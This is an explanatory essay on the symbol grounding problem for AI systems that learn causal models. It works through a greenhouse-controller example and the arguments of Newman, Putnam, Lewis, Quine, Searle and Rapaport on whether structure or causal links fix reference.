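# Could an AI That Models Causes Learn What Its Internal Symbols Refer To Without Human Help?

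## The question, and what counts as human grounding

Many AI systems learn a model of their surroundings and use it to predict and act. The model consists of internal states, which may be symbols in a program or patterns of activity in a neural network. People who study these systems often describe the states as standing for things, such as a road or a wall. Reference is the relation between a state and the thing it stands for, and grounding is whatever gives the state its reference. Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over whether a machine's states can have reference of their own or get it only from people, a question known as the symbol grounding problem. Systems that learn causes and effects raise the question clearly, because their predictions can be right even when nobody has named any of their variables.

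An automatic greenhouse controller might use its sensor readings to learn three variables, each either 0 or 1, and store them as z1, z2 and z3. It might also learn that z1 and z2 both cause z3. A gardener who looked inside would say that z1 is the heater, z2 the lamp and z3 high temperature, but the controller's memory contains none of those words.

It does contain numbers. The variable z1 is 1 with probability 0.3 and z2 is 1 with probability 0.6, independently of each other. The probability that z3 is 1 depends on both:

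| z1 | z2 | Probability of this pair | Probability that z3 = 1, given the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives 0.028 + 0.084 + 0.168 + 0.162 = 0.442, so the greenhouse is hot about 44% of the time.

If a jammed relay holds the heater on, the lamp behaves as before, so the probability that z3 is 1 becomes 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.82. If the relay holds the lamp on instead, the heater keeps its usual 0.3 probability of being on, and the result is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55. Holding either one off gives 0.28. Holding the heater on rather than off therefore raises the probability of high temperature by 0.54, while holding the lamp on rather than off raises it by 0.27.

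The jammed relay is an intervention because it sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, where the flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. If you pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match, the flame may be low whatever the gas level. The low flame leaves the meat rare but does not change the gas level, because intervening on the flame changes only its effects, not its causes. In the greenhouse, seeing that z3 is 1 raises the probability that z1 is 1 from 0.3 to about 0.56 (0.246 divided by 0.442). Making z3 equal to 1 by lighting a bonfire against the glass leaves that probability at 0.3, because the bonfire does not switch on the heater. If an intervention had to be carried out by a person, human involvement would be required by definition.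 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* instead describes an intervention as an outside causal process with no essential connection to human action.

A world model is an internal structure that a system uses to predict how its environment behaves, and a causal model is a world model that also predicts what would happen under interventions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is. Its own definition requires a world model to predict both how observations correlate and how the environment changes under intervention. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only that a network represent the current state of the world, and leave the effects of actions for later work. They exclude bare lookup tables,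 because a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board position from a list of move sequences, and they see little use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

A table of past observations also fails in a more practical way. Suppose the gardener runs the heater on half of the occasions when the lamp is on, and never otherwise. The heater is still on 30% of the time and the lamp 60%, but in the records z3 is 1 in 90% of the cases where z1 is 1, because the lamp was on every time. If the heater were held on regardless of the lamp, the figure would still be 0.82. Calculating that requires the 0.7 probability that z3 is 1 when the heater is on and the lamp is off. The records cannot supply it because that case never occurred, so someone or something has to try it. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) states that, in general,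 predicting from a recorded action matches the effect of setting that action only if the recorded action carries no further information about the world once the model has taken the history into account.

A causal model in this sense does not settle what would have happened on a particular occasion already observed. Suppose that one night the heater was on, the lamp was off and the greenhouse was hot. Would it have been hot without the heater? The table gives a probability of 0.1 for nights in general, but for that night it only narrows the probability to between 0 and 0.14, because the table doesn't show whether the nights that turn hot with the heater on include those that would have turned hot anyway. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) argues more generally that even a perfect generative model cannot recover such individual counterfactuals from recorded transitions alone.

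### Three questions about z1

The arithmetic above does not depend on the word "heater". A causal model is a formal object, and McDonald observes in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that it has no real-world content until it has an interpretation. One of McDonald's examples is an equation that makes Z equal to 1 whenever X or Y is 1. On one interpretation, the equation is about Suzy and Billy throwing rocks and a window shattering. A wider interpretation also covers Jamie, Bobby and a bottle. An interpretation has to meet some conditions: the values of one variable must exclude each other and exhaust the possibilities, and different variables must stand for distinct things. Heater, lamp and high temperature meet these conditions, but so would two taps and a full tank with the same frequencies.

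Modeling causes and having symbols that refer to things seem to be separate abilities. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) holds that a system could ground every symbol and still model only which things occur together, and that a system can model causal structure over ungrounded variables. Whether the right causal structure could still produce reference is open to argument, and that argument quickly goes wrong if it treats three separate questions as one.

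One question is whether the internal symbol z1 refers to the heater. It matters here whether the meaning is derived or intrinsic. A state's meaning is derived if it exists only because someone designs, uses or interprets the state that way, and intrinsic if it doesn't depend on any outside interpreter. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives a clear example of each. If ants wandering over sand happen to trace a word, the word has meaning only for someone who reads it, but cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges represent edges even if no neuroscientist interprets their activity.

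Another question is whether the controller could learn that z1 refers to the heater. This requires much more than reference alone, though the two are easy to confuse. The variable might refer to the heater even if the controller has no way of representing z1, the heater and the relation between them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the states of language models can refer to things, but expressly do not claim that the models know what those states mean. It is also unclear what learning the reference would involve. If it means connecting z1 to the English word "heater", people have to supply the word. If it means connecting z1 to further evidence about the same object, a camera might be enough, since the controller could discover that z1 is 1 whenever a metal box in the corner of the picture glows. But the picture of the box is another internal state, and we can also ask what that state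 refers to.

The remaining question is whether an observer could find out what z1 refers to. Researchers often try to do this with the symbols that AI systems learn. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) describes a system that invents its own predicates while it learns a game about crossing lava, and the paper then matches these predicates to human concepts. One predicate, p2, appears in both the rule for dying and the rule for moving. *Probing the Latent World* (2026), which extracts discrete symbols from a video model called V-JEPA 2, warns that a symbol with the index 5 has no intrinsic meaning, and that investigators must establish its meaning, if any, by checking which physical conditions map to it. "Establish" can mean "discover" or "bring about", so investigators might be answering the observer's question by discovering what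 the symbol stands for, or they might be supplying the reference themselves.

Li and colleagues give the observer's test a precise form. Write W for the world, α for the observation process that turns the world into sensor data, and f₁ for the part of the network that turns data into internal activity. Let φ be a function from the world to some simplified description, such as "heater on" or "heater off", and g a simple function that reads a description off the internal activity. The network contains a world model if the two routes agree:

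φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In the greenhouse, this means that looking at the heater gives the same answer as running the controller on the sensor readings and reading z1. In practice, researchers train g on examples and call it a probe. Both g and φ have to be simple, because otherwise one could pick any g, define φ to match and declare success. For a world too messy to write down mathematically, Li and colleagues suggest that φ should be something people can describe in terms they understand. That is a sensible rule for experiments, but a variable that tracked something for which people have no concept could fail the test, and the failure would be weak evidence about whether the variable refers.

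A passed test can mislead as well. Smoke tells an observer about fire, and nobody thinks that smoke refers to fire.

All three questions are narrower than whether the controller understands anything or is conscious. A map of Paris, for example, refers to Paris without understanding or experiencing anything.

### What people put in

Human grounding is reference that depends on people. They can supply it to the greenhouse controller in at least six ways. An engineer may name a variable "heater". She also chooses the sensors, and a controller with a thermometer and a current meter can track things that a controller with only a microphone cannot. Someone may label each reading "heater on" or "heater off". People wrote any manuals the controller learns from. Someone sets the reward, perhaps a point for every hour below thirty degrees. The gardener interprets the output. *A Categorical Analysis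 of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) describes people at both ends of a language model's process. They write the content that becomes training data, and a user's interpretation turns the model's output into claims about the world. In that analysis, only the human route to such claims includes a direct link between experience and the world.

The strictest reading of "without human grounding" in the literature is the zero semantical commitment condition, from Taddeo and Floridi's *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005). It forbids any meanings that are pre-installed in the machine or uploaded by someone who already understands meanings. The machine may use its own computational and perceptual resources, including sensors, as long as these contain no meanings themselves. Taddeo and Floridi apply the condition strictly to PERC, an imagined robot with a camera and neural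 networks that supposedly arrives at the category "quadruped animal" by itself. They count the grounding as extrinsic if the networks learn from a selected training set with feedback. Networks that learn without such supervision still need biases and feature detectors that a supervisor built in, and a person still has to check whether the resulting groups make sense.

A looser reading forbids only human help that tells the system what its variables stand for. People may build the machine, decide what it senses and give it a goal, but they may not supply names, labels or sentences about heaters.

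| What people do | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Name the variables | Forbids | Forbids |
| Choose the sensors | Permits, without built-in feature detectors | Permits |
| Label the data | Forbids | Forbids |
| Write the training text | Forbids | Forbids |
| Set the rewards | Forbids, as a form of human feedback | Permits |
| Interpret the outputs | Forbids | Permits as a check, not as the source of meaning |

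The strict reading may be too strict to be useful. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that nothing can meet the zero-commitment condition, not even its proponents' own solution. If he is right, the strict reading makes the answer to the whole question "no" for any machine. Edge detectors in animals' visual cortex are a standard example of intrinsic meaning, yet to the extent that they are inborn, they look like the pre-installed semantic resources that the condition forbids. Taddeo and Floridi could reply that evolution is not a supervisor with meanings of its own, but their ban on innate meanings applies regardless of what installed them. The complaint about checking PERC's output also seems to confuse discovering a meaning with creating it. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that users could *misread* a system whose states had meanings of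 their own, which is possible only if those meanings exist before anyone checks.

The loose reading has a weakness of its own, because it is unclear how far a reward differs from a label. A reward of one point for every cool hour is defined without reference to z3, but it favours controllers in which some variable tracks the temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adjusting a language model to human preferences is one way for its states to acquire functions that involve the world, and that the resulting meaning is intrinsic. A state can thus owe its reference to people's past involvement and keep it without an interpreter, so human grounding is distinct from derived meaning, though the two overlap.

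### Three broad answers

One answer is that structure is enough to determine what a symbol refers to. On this view, the variable z1 refers to the heater because z1, z2 and z3 are related to one another as the heater, lamp and temperature are. A mapping under which relations among internal states match relations among outside things is called a structural correspondence. The view is one version of what *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) calls the relational conception, on which a model represents its target if the right relations hold between the two.

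On a second view, z1 must meet two conditions in addition to the mirroring. It must carry information about the heater through some causal link, and learning must have kept it because carrying that information was useful to the system. Neither condition involves an interpreter. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a version of this view for language models.

Others hold that z1 refers to the heater only because people built the controller, trained it or interpreted it that way. Floridi and colleagues take this view of language models, which they say avoid the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, makes the milder claim that a language model may have a real but derivative kind of reference, inherited through text from human dealings with the world. Philosophers of science have a related dispute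 about models in general. According to *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, substantive accounts of scientific representation require people to establish the relation between model and target by interpreting the model, a step that ordinary practice with neural networks omits.

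## Arguments that structure alone does not fix reference (1928–1984)

The mathematician Max Newman made the best-known objection to the idea that structure is enough, before electronic computers existed. He was responding to *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. When we hear notes of different pitch, for example, we can infer that their causes differ in some respect that varies with pitch, but not what that respect is like in itself. Newman thought this would leave us knowing almost nothing.

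*Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) defines two collections as having the same structure if you can pair their members one to one so that a relation holds between members of the first collection exactly when a second relation holds between their partners. Newman's example is a group of people and a sheet of paper with a dot for each person, where a line joins the dots of any two people who know each other. The people and the dots have the same structure, although knowing someone is nothing like being joined by a line.

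Suppose that all we know about some part of the world is that its members have a certain structure under some relation or other. This is bound to be true if there are the right number of members:

1. Choose a structure, such as four dots that lines join in a ring.
2. Choose any four objects, such as a spoon, a goat, a tax return and the Moon.
3. Pair each dot with an object, in any order.
4. Define a relation that holds between two objects exactly when a line joins their dots.

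The four objects now form a ring under the relation from step 4. The steps work for any four objects, so someone who learns that the objects form a ring under *some* relation learns only that there are four of them.

Newman considered the objection that the relation in step 4 is illegitimate. He called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. But once the things have names, it is easy to find relations that have the required structure and are not fictitious. In his example, four events are named a, α, β and γ, and the structure links a to each of the others, with no other links. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" has exactly that structure. Russell's defenders would then have to require an *important* relation, but Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they hold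 between.

Newman saw one way out, which was to admit that we know one relation directly. He suggested "causal proximity", the relation between events that overlap or happen next to each other. The claim that the world has a certain structure under that relation is substantial. But anyone who makes it has given up Russell's view that we know only structure, and must also explain how a relation we first find among our own perceptions extends to atoms. Russell answered Newman in a letter of 24 April 1928. His view of the objection is still disputed, because Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter's text.

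Unless the relation is fixed, the greenhouse controller's table of probabilities can also fit a stone on a beach. We can sort any 1,000 hours of the stone's history into piles of 280, 120, 420 and 180. Let z1 be 1 in the second and fourth piles, and let z2 be 1 in the third and fourth. Let z3 be 1 in 28, 84, 168 and 162 hours from the four piles, respectively. The stone's hours now match every probability in the table. If the model counts as correct whenever something in the world has these frequencies, it can hardly be wrong.

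A causal model also predicts that holding z1 at 1 would make z3 equal to 1 more often, and there is no way to hold an arbitrary set of hours at 1. This rules out the stone, as long as "would make" has its ordinary meaning.

### Putnam's permutations

Half a century later, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that we cannot assume words have their ordinary meanings. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) attacks what he calls metaphysical realism, the view that a theory could fit every observation, meet every standard of good science and still be false. For that view to hold, something must attach words to things in the world, and Putnam argues that neither observation nor theory can. Much of the paper relies on theorems of mathematical logic, but the simplest version of the argument only requires a permutation, a rearrangement of the objects that words stand for.

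Consider a world that contains only Tom, who is a cat, and Rex, who is a dog. Tom fears Rex. Now swap the two animals and adjust every word to match:

| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | Tom | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Tom |
| "is a cat" | applies to Tom | applies to Rex |
| "is a dog" | applies to Rex | applies to Tom |
| "fears" | holds from Tom to Rex | holds from Rex to Tom |

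"Tom is a cat" is still true, because "Tom" now stands for Rex and "is a cat" now applies to Rex. "Tom fears Rex" is still true for the same kind of reason. In general, let π be any permutation of the objects in the world. If a name stood for a, let it now stand for π(a). If a predicate applied to the objects in a set F, let it now apply to the set π[F], which contains π(x) for every x in F. Then:

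new sentence true ⇔ π(a) is in π[F] ⇔ a is in F ⇔ old sentence true

The same adjustment works for relations. Sentences with "all" and "some" also keep their truth values, because π neither adds nor removes objects. You could therefore know the truth value of every sentence in a language without knowing what any of its words stands for.

Putnam extended the argument from what is true to what could have been true in his book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Abbott and Hauser's *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (1995) describes his example, which uses two invented words, "cat\*" and "mat\*". If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, cats\* are cats and mats\* are mats. Otherwise, the two words apply to things that are never on one another. "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is then true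 in the same possible circumstances as "A cat is on a mat", although the words differ in what they refer to. As Abbott and Hauser put it, fixing the truth conditions of sentences does not fix what the words in them denote.

The predictions in a causal model can be reinterpreted in the same way. Putnam imagines knowing, to within some finite precision, the probability of every observable result of every possible action. This is more than any controller could learn by experiment, yet he argues that an unintended interpretation could still agree with all of it. He also rejects appeals to what *would* happen. If we treat "A would bring about B" as one more relation between events, we can reinterpret it along with everything else. Under a suitable reinterpretation, even the predictions about holding z1 at 1 are true of the stone.

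### The greenhouse and the pumping station

Few people would seriously suggest that z1 refers to the stone, but some rivals to the heater are ordinary. A pumping station in the next town might have a pump that runs 30% of the time and an outlet valve that is shut 60% of the time, independently of each other. Its pressure gauge would read high with probability 0.1 when the pump is off and the valve is open, 0.7 when the pump is on and the valve is open, 0.4 when the pump is off and the valve is shut, and 0.9 when the pump is on and the valve is shut.

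The controller's model fits the pumping station perfectly. If a fault holds the pump on, the gauge reads high 82% of the time. If a fault holds the valve shut, it reads high 55% of the time. Someone who sees a high reading should raise the probability that the pump is on from 0.3 to about 0.56, but someone who pushes the needle up with a finger should leave it at 0.3. This rival requires the world to contain a suitable pumping station, but it doesn't depend on any of Putnam's reinterpretations, because "cause" and "would" keep their ordinary meanings.

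The controller's numbers do help if we already know that the model is about the greenhouse. There are six ways to pair three variables with the heater, the lamp and high temperature, and only one of them fits, because the heater and the lamp differ in how often they are on and in how much they raise the temperature. But that depends on the particular numbers. Suppose instead that each is on half the time and that they have equal effects:

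| z1 | z2 | Probability of this pair | Probability that z3 = 1, given the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.9 |

Holding z1 at 1 now makes the probability that z3 is 1 equal to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. Holding z2 at 1 gives the same probability, and holding either at 0 gives 0.35. Exchanging z1 and z2 changes none of the numbers, so nothing in the model determines which of them is the heater. The model still distinguishes causes from effects, since holding z3 at 1 changes neither z1 nor z2. Two of the six pairings therefore remain.

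A model with thousands of variables would probably have few exact doubles and few symmetries, so a defender of structure could fairly call these cases coincidences. Experiments in blind matching, which pairs the items of two representations using only their internal relations, test how much that rarity helps in practice. But Putnam's permutations do not become rarer as a model grows, and added detail can rule out pumping stations only if something has already settled what "cause" means.

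### Causal links as "just more theory"

The obvious candidate for fixing what a symbol refers to is its actual causal connection to a thing. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Putnam developed the causal theory of reference, Kripke for proper names and Putnam for words such as "water". In this theory, somebody first names a thing, and others pick up the name and intend to use it for the same thing. A person who believes nothing true about Aristotle can refer to him because a chain of speakers leads back to people who knew him. On this account, what a word refers to does not depend only on the speaker's state of mind. *Meaning and reference* (Putnam, 1973) describes people in identical psychological states who refer to different things.

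The same could be true of two identical controllers, one in the greenhouse and one in the pumping station. Their memories might match bit for bit, but changes in the heater would change z1 in the first and changes in the pump would change z1 in the second. Under a causal theory, the two symbols can therefore have different referents.

However, it cannot be exactly the theory that Kripke and Putnam proposed. As Putnam acknowledges, their accounts rely on people's intentions and on "naming ceremonies", and they assume that people can already single out what they are naming. If the controller's symbols got their reference this way, humans would be grounding them. Putnam also discusses a later version, which he attributes to Gareth Evans, in which a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that contain it. This version could apply to a machine, but a causal chain has many links. Putnam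 notes that textbooks may be the dominant cause of our beliefs about electrons, and in the greenhouse a relay, a heater, a current and a meter all help to cause the value of z1. Evans handles such cases by restricting which kinds of causal chain count.

Putnam's main reply would apply even to a correct causal theory of reference. Adding such a theory, he writes, "is just adding more theory". Suppose we add the sentence "'cat' refers to whatever normally causes people to say 'cat'". After a permutation, "causes" stands for a rearranged relation, "refers" changes to match, and the sentence is as true as before. The causal theory would help only if "causes" already stood for one definite relation, and we would then need to explain what made it stand for that relation.

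### A controller that models its own sensors

A sophisticated controller might try to work out for itself what its symbols refer to. Say that it reads the heater's current from a meter and stores the result in a memory cell. It could add a variable c for the meter reading and a variable m for the content of the cell, and then experiment:

| What the controller does | Heater | Meter reading | Memory cell |
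|---|---|---|---|
| Switches the heater on | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Disconnects the meter | Stays the same | Changes | Changes |
| Overwrites the memory cell | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |

The AI cannot look at the heater directly, but after disconnecting the meter it could check whether the thermometer still behaves as if the heater were on. From these results, it could learn that z1 causes c and that c causes m. If it also had a rule that a symbol refers to whatever normally determines the content of its memory cell, it would conclude that the symbol in the cell refers to z1.

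This is a real achievement, because the controller can now tell a broken meter from a cold heater and can represent that its own memory is wrong. Putnam does not dismiss such projects either. He holds that a scientific description of how our representation of the world arises must include the interactions that produce it.

But the controller in the pumping station could run the same experiments with a flow meter, and it would end up with the same variables, arrows and conclusion. The enlarged model fits both places just as the original did, and the variable z1 in "the symbol refers to z1" needs a referent as much as the symbol in the cell does. Putnam makes this point about the sentence "'cat' refers to cats". The sentence rules out an unintended interpretation of "cat" only if the language it is written in already has its intended interpretation.

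The most influential answer to Putnam is that a causal link can fix reference without anybody describing it. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, distinguishes two requirements that are easy to confuse. The first is that an interpretation must make our *theory* of the causal link true, which we can always achieve by reinterpreting the word "causes". The second is that the interpretation must conform to the link itself. Reinterpreting "causes" does not change that link, just as reinterpreting the word "rope" in a ship's log does not untie the ship.

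Putnam can always ask how the words in this answer refer. Lewis, who credits the point to Michael Devitt, replies that this is a way of winning the argument without being right. The causal theorist has to use words to describe the causal link, and the sceptic can challenge those words every time, but they may refer because of that same link.

Lewis seems right about this. Putnam shows that no *description* of a causal link could fix reference, but it doesn't follow that the link itself couldn't. If Lewis is right, whether the controller has learned what z1 refers to depends on whether its symbols already referred to anything. If the wiring makes z1 refer to the heater, the conclusion "the symbol refers to z1" is about the heater, and the controller has discovered something true about its own symbol. In the pumping station, the same conclusion is about the pump. Neither controller could tell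 from its memory alone which of the two it was, so anyone who thinks that knowing a symbol's referent requires ruling out such a double will say that neither has learned it. If the wiring doesn't make the symbols refer to anything, the extra variables don't either.

Part of the disagreement may come from how we picture perception. In *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference*, Reynolds says that Putnam later turned his argument against indirect realism, the view that we directly perceive only intermediaries such as sense data. Reynolds thinks this target makes better sense of Putnam's earlier replies to causal theorists. The worry seems more natural if we imagine that a controller has access only to its sensor readings and must infer what lies behind them than if we count the readings as part of its contact with the heater.

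### Lewis on natural properties

Lewis defended causal theorists against the "just more theory" reply but did not rely on a causal link himself. He thought causal theories often work but sometimes fail, and that it is better to include causes among the descriptions we associate with a word. Those descriptions really are more theory, so he needed something else to limit what they could refer to.

Lewis proposed that what a word refers to depends partly on the things themselves. Most classes we could define are arbitrary, and only a few follow real similarities and differences in nature. Those few are more eligible to be what words refer to, and eligibility comes in degrees. Silver things are a more eligible class than metal things, and green things are less eligible than either. "Grue" things, a standard philosophical example of an artificial class, are less eligible still. They are roughly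 the things that are green up to a certain date and blue after it. The most eligible properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Cats and puddles are less eligible, and they get what eligibility they have from long chains of definition that lead back to physics. On this view, the right interpretation is the one that best balances making our theory true with choosing eligible referents.

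This proposal rules out the stone, because the hours in each pile have nothing in common. It also rules out an interpretation on which z1 refers to the heater until the end of this year and to the pump afterwards. But it doesn't rule out the pumping station, because a running pump is about as natural as a heater that is on. It also doesn't help when the heater and the lamp have equal probabilities and equal effects. We also need the causal link to exclude those interpretations.

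Critics usually object that Lewis assumes what he needs to explain. Newman had already considered whether "importance" might be a basic feature of the world and called the idea absurd. Lewis credits Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument, and reports that Putnam called Lewis's elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". In *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), van Fraassen labels the position "anti-nominalism" because it holds that classes are real and that nature divides them into arbitrary and natural ones. Lewis answers that physicists already claim to discover which properties are special, so anyone who takes physics at face value has accepted the distinction.

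This defends natural properties well, but it doesn't explain why *reference* should favour them. Lewis argues largely by elimination: Putnam's conclusion is incredible, so something must constrain reference, and naturalness would do so. He says we can be confident that there is some further constraint "whether or not we can find out what it is". For the greenhouse, we would also like to know what about the controller, or about how it learned, connects z1 to the more natural candidate.

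### Gavagai

Some rival interpretations remain even if a word's referent must be natural and causally linked to its use. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "food", "let's go hunting", "momentary stage of a rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Whenever a rabbit is present, so are a stage of a rabbit and its undetached parts, and all of these reflect light into the speaker's eyes. Lewis concedes that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts are only a little less eligible as referents than rabbits, if at all.

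Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives an empirical answer. Let G be the symbol in the speaker's brain that activates when the speaker says "gavagai". With enough observations, we can find out whether G predicts rabbits better than, say, food or a hunt. If no experiment in the speaker's normal surroundings could distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, Armstrong counts G as a symbol for both and treats the two as synonymous. We could also check whether the speaker has separate internal symbols for "part" and "undetached", and whether these activate with G.

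This works well for an observer of the greenhouse. Someone who compared the controller's z1 with the heater and with the distant pump would soon find that it tracks the heater. Switching the heater and the lamp separately would show which symbol goes with which, even when the two have equal probabilities and effects. It is harder to tell whether z1 means "the heater is on" or "current is flowing to the heater". These normally go together, so Armstrong would treat them as the same in ordinary conditions. If the heating element broke while the heater's fan continued to draw current, z1 would still be 1. That value could be a mistake about the heater or a correct report about the current. Armstrong allows that in unfamiliar situations we would be unsure whether a symbol had meant something all along or was being extended to a new case.

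His test also assumes that the observer can already refer to rabbits. It relies on that ability to connect G to rabbits, so it does not answer Putnam, who would ask the same question about the observer's word "rabbit".

### What follows for people and machines

Putnam's permutation argument does not show that a machine's symbols need a human interpreter, although his remark that "We interpret our languages or nothing does" sounds like support for that view. His examples are human words such as "cat", and he extends the argument to any language in which the brain might do its thinking. If permutations showed that z1 refers to the heater only because the gardener interprets it, they would equally show that the gardener's thought about the heater needs an interpreter, and so on without end. Putnam did not believe that "cat" might refer to dogs. As Abbott and Hauser explain, he was trying to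 reduce metaphysical realism to absurdity. He concluded that the way we use a language must already fix its interpretation, because nothing added afterwards could.

The arguments do show that a set of symbols cannot all get their reference solely from their relations to one another, however many symbols there are and however accurate the model is. But if some symbols already refer to things, structure can give new symbols reference too. Lewis's example is a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain crimes. The name acquires a referent because "crime" and the other words in the description already refer to things. In the same way, if z3 already refers to the temperature of the greenhouse, the controller could introduce z4 for whatever lowers that temperature on windy afternoons. z4 might then refer to a loose window pane that no sensor detects and nobody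 has mentioned.

It is still an open question what gives z3 its reference. A wire from a thermometer might be enough, or the controller might also have to use z3 in the right way, perhaps by relying on the match between its model and the greenhouse to keep the plants alive. Putnam's phrase "the way we use our language" does not settle whether a machine's use of its own symbols would count.

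## From symbols named by programmers to robots that form their own (1976–2008)

AI researchers met a simpler version of the problem in their own programs, which were made of symbols with English names. It was easy to assume that a symbol called GOAL was a goal. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that such names misled people, most of all the programmers who chose them. He said that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has only assumed that the program understands. He suggested that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he can still persuade anyone that the program understands. Melanie Mitchell later used McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics" to name a common fallacy about AI, as *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts.

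### Renaming the symbols

Suppose a programmer writes a small greenhouse adviser with two rules:

- If HOT(GREENHOUSE) and CLOSED(VENT), then WORRIED(ADVISER).
- If WORRIED(ADVISER), then print "Please open the vent".

It is tempting to say that this program worries about the plants. After renaming, the rules look like this:

- If G12(G3) and G7(G5), then G34(G1).
- If G34(G1), then print message 8.

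The program runs exactly as before, but G34 is clearly just a mark that one rule writes and the other reads. The only thing in the program that resembled worry was the word the programmer chose.

McDermott's test is less damaging to HOT, because the result depends on how G12(G3) gets into the program's memory. If the gardener types it in on warm days, its connection with heat runs through the gardener. If a thermometer sets it whenever the temperature passes thirty degrees, the connection survives the renaming, because changing the name doesn't change the wiring. The test therefore exposes claims that rest on names alone, but it can't show that G12 refers to nothing, since neurons have no labels either. The greenhouse controller with the variables z1, z2 and z3 has no meaningful names to replace, so passing the test shows little about it.

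In 1991, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum used renaming to make the opposite point. They claimed that if someone renamed all the predicates in Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge, as G001, G002 and so on, people could use their knowledge of the world to work out the original names. Nobody could do this with the two-rule adviser, whose rules might equally be about a full bath and a closed drain, but a huge number of facts would fit far fewer alternatives. However, the people doing the reconstruction would already know that the database was about ordinary things. Like Armstrong's observer of "gavagai", they would rely on words that already refer, so their success would not answer Newman's objection to structure.

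### The Chinese room and the robot

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that no program could understand anything just by manipulating symbols. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese writing, which he cannot read. The rulebook, which identifies characters only by their shapes, tells him which ones to pass back. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. Since a computer following the same rules would do nothing more than he does, Searle concluded that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

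According to the "robot reply", the room needs a body. If we put the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, its symbol for a cup would be connected to cups, because the robot could see them and pick them up.

Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the slips now come from the camera, and some of the characters he passes back make the arms move, but he doesn't know this. To him, the camera's input is just more symbols. He added that people who make the robot reply concede his main point, because they hold that understanding requires causal relations with the world as well as symbol manipulation.

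This answer is a stronger argument about understanding than about reference, since a map of Paris refers to Paris without understanding anything. Searle, inside the robot, couldn't tell what the symbols refer to, but that doesn't settle whether they refer to anything.

Critics also objected that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. This answer is harder to extend to the robot, because he could memorise its program but not the camera and arms that the robot reply relies on.

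### Rapaport's syntactic semantics

The computer scientist William Rapaport agreed that what a system takes in becomes more symbols, but he thought this helped the machine. His *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* (2002) defends the view that relations among symbols are enough for understanding. Suppose a program stores both the symbol HEATER and a camera picture of the heater. The relation between them is then a relation between two items in memory, which the program can use like any other.

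Rapaport describes understanding something new as matching it to something we already understand. This can't go on forever, so at some point we must understand a set of symbols simply by being able to work with them. He thinks this is how we understand the language we think in.

Rapaport's main example is Cassie, a program whose "mind" is a network of linked nodes. When Cassie is told that something is round, it adds a node for roundness. If it then learns that round things have curved surfaces, the node gains another link and, in his view, more meaning. Someone who knows only that elephants have trunks knows very little about trunks, but each node means more as the network grows. A fax machine understands nothing of the text it transmits because it has no such network to connect the text to.

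However, Rapaport separates meaning in this sense from denotation, the relation between a word and an object in the world. He writes that denotation is "a relation that Cassie cannot deal with for herself". Another agent, Oscar, can say that Cassie's word "round" denotes a particular object. But Oscar does so through his own representation of the object, so he has a similar limitation.

This theory gives the symbols in the greenhouse and pumping station controllers the same meanings, because their networks are identical. Rapaport can accept that result. He holds that we need the outside view to check whether an agent's thoughts correspond to the world, but not to explain how the agent understands. Even if he is right about understanding, the theory doesn't explain what makes z1 refer to a heater rather than a pump.

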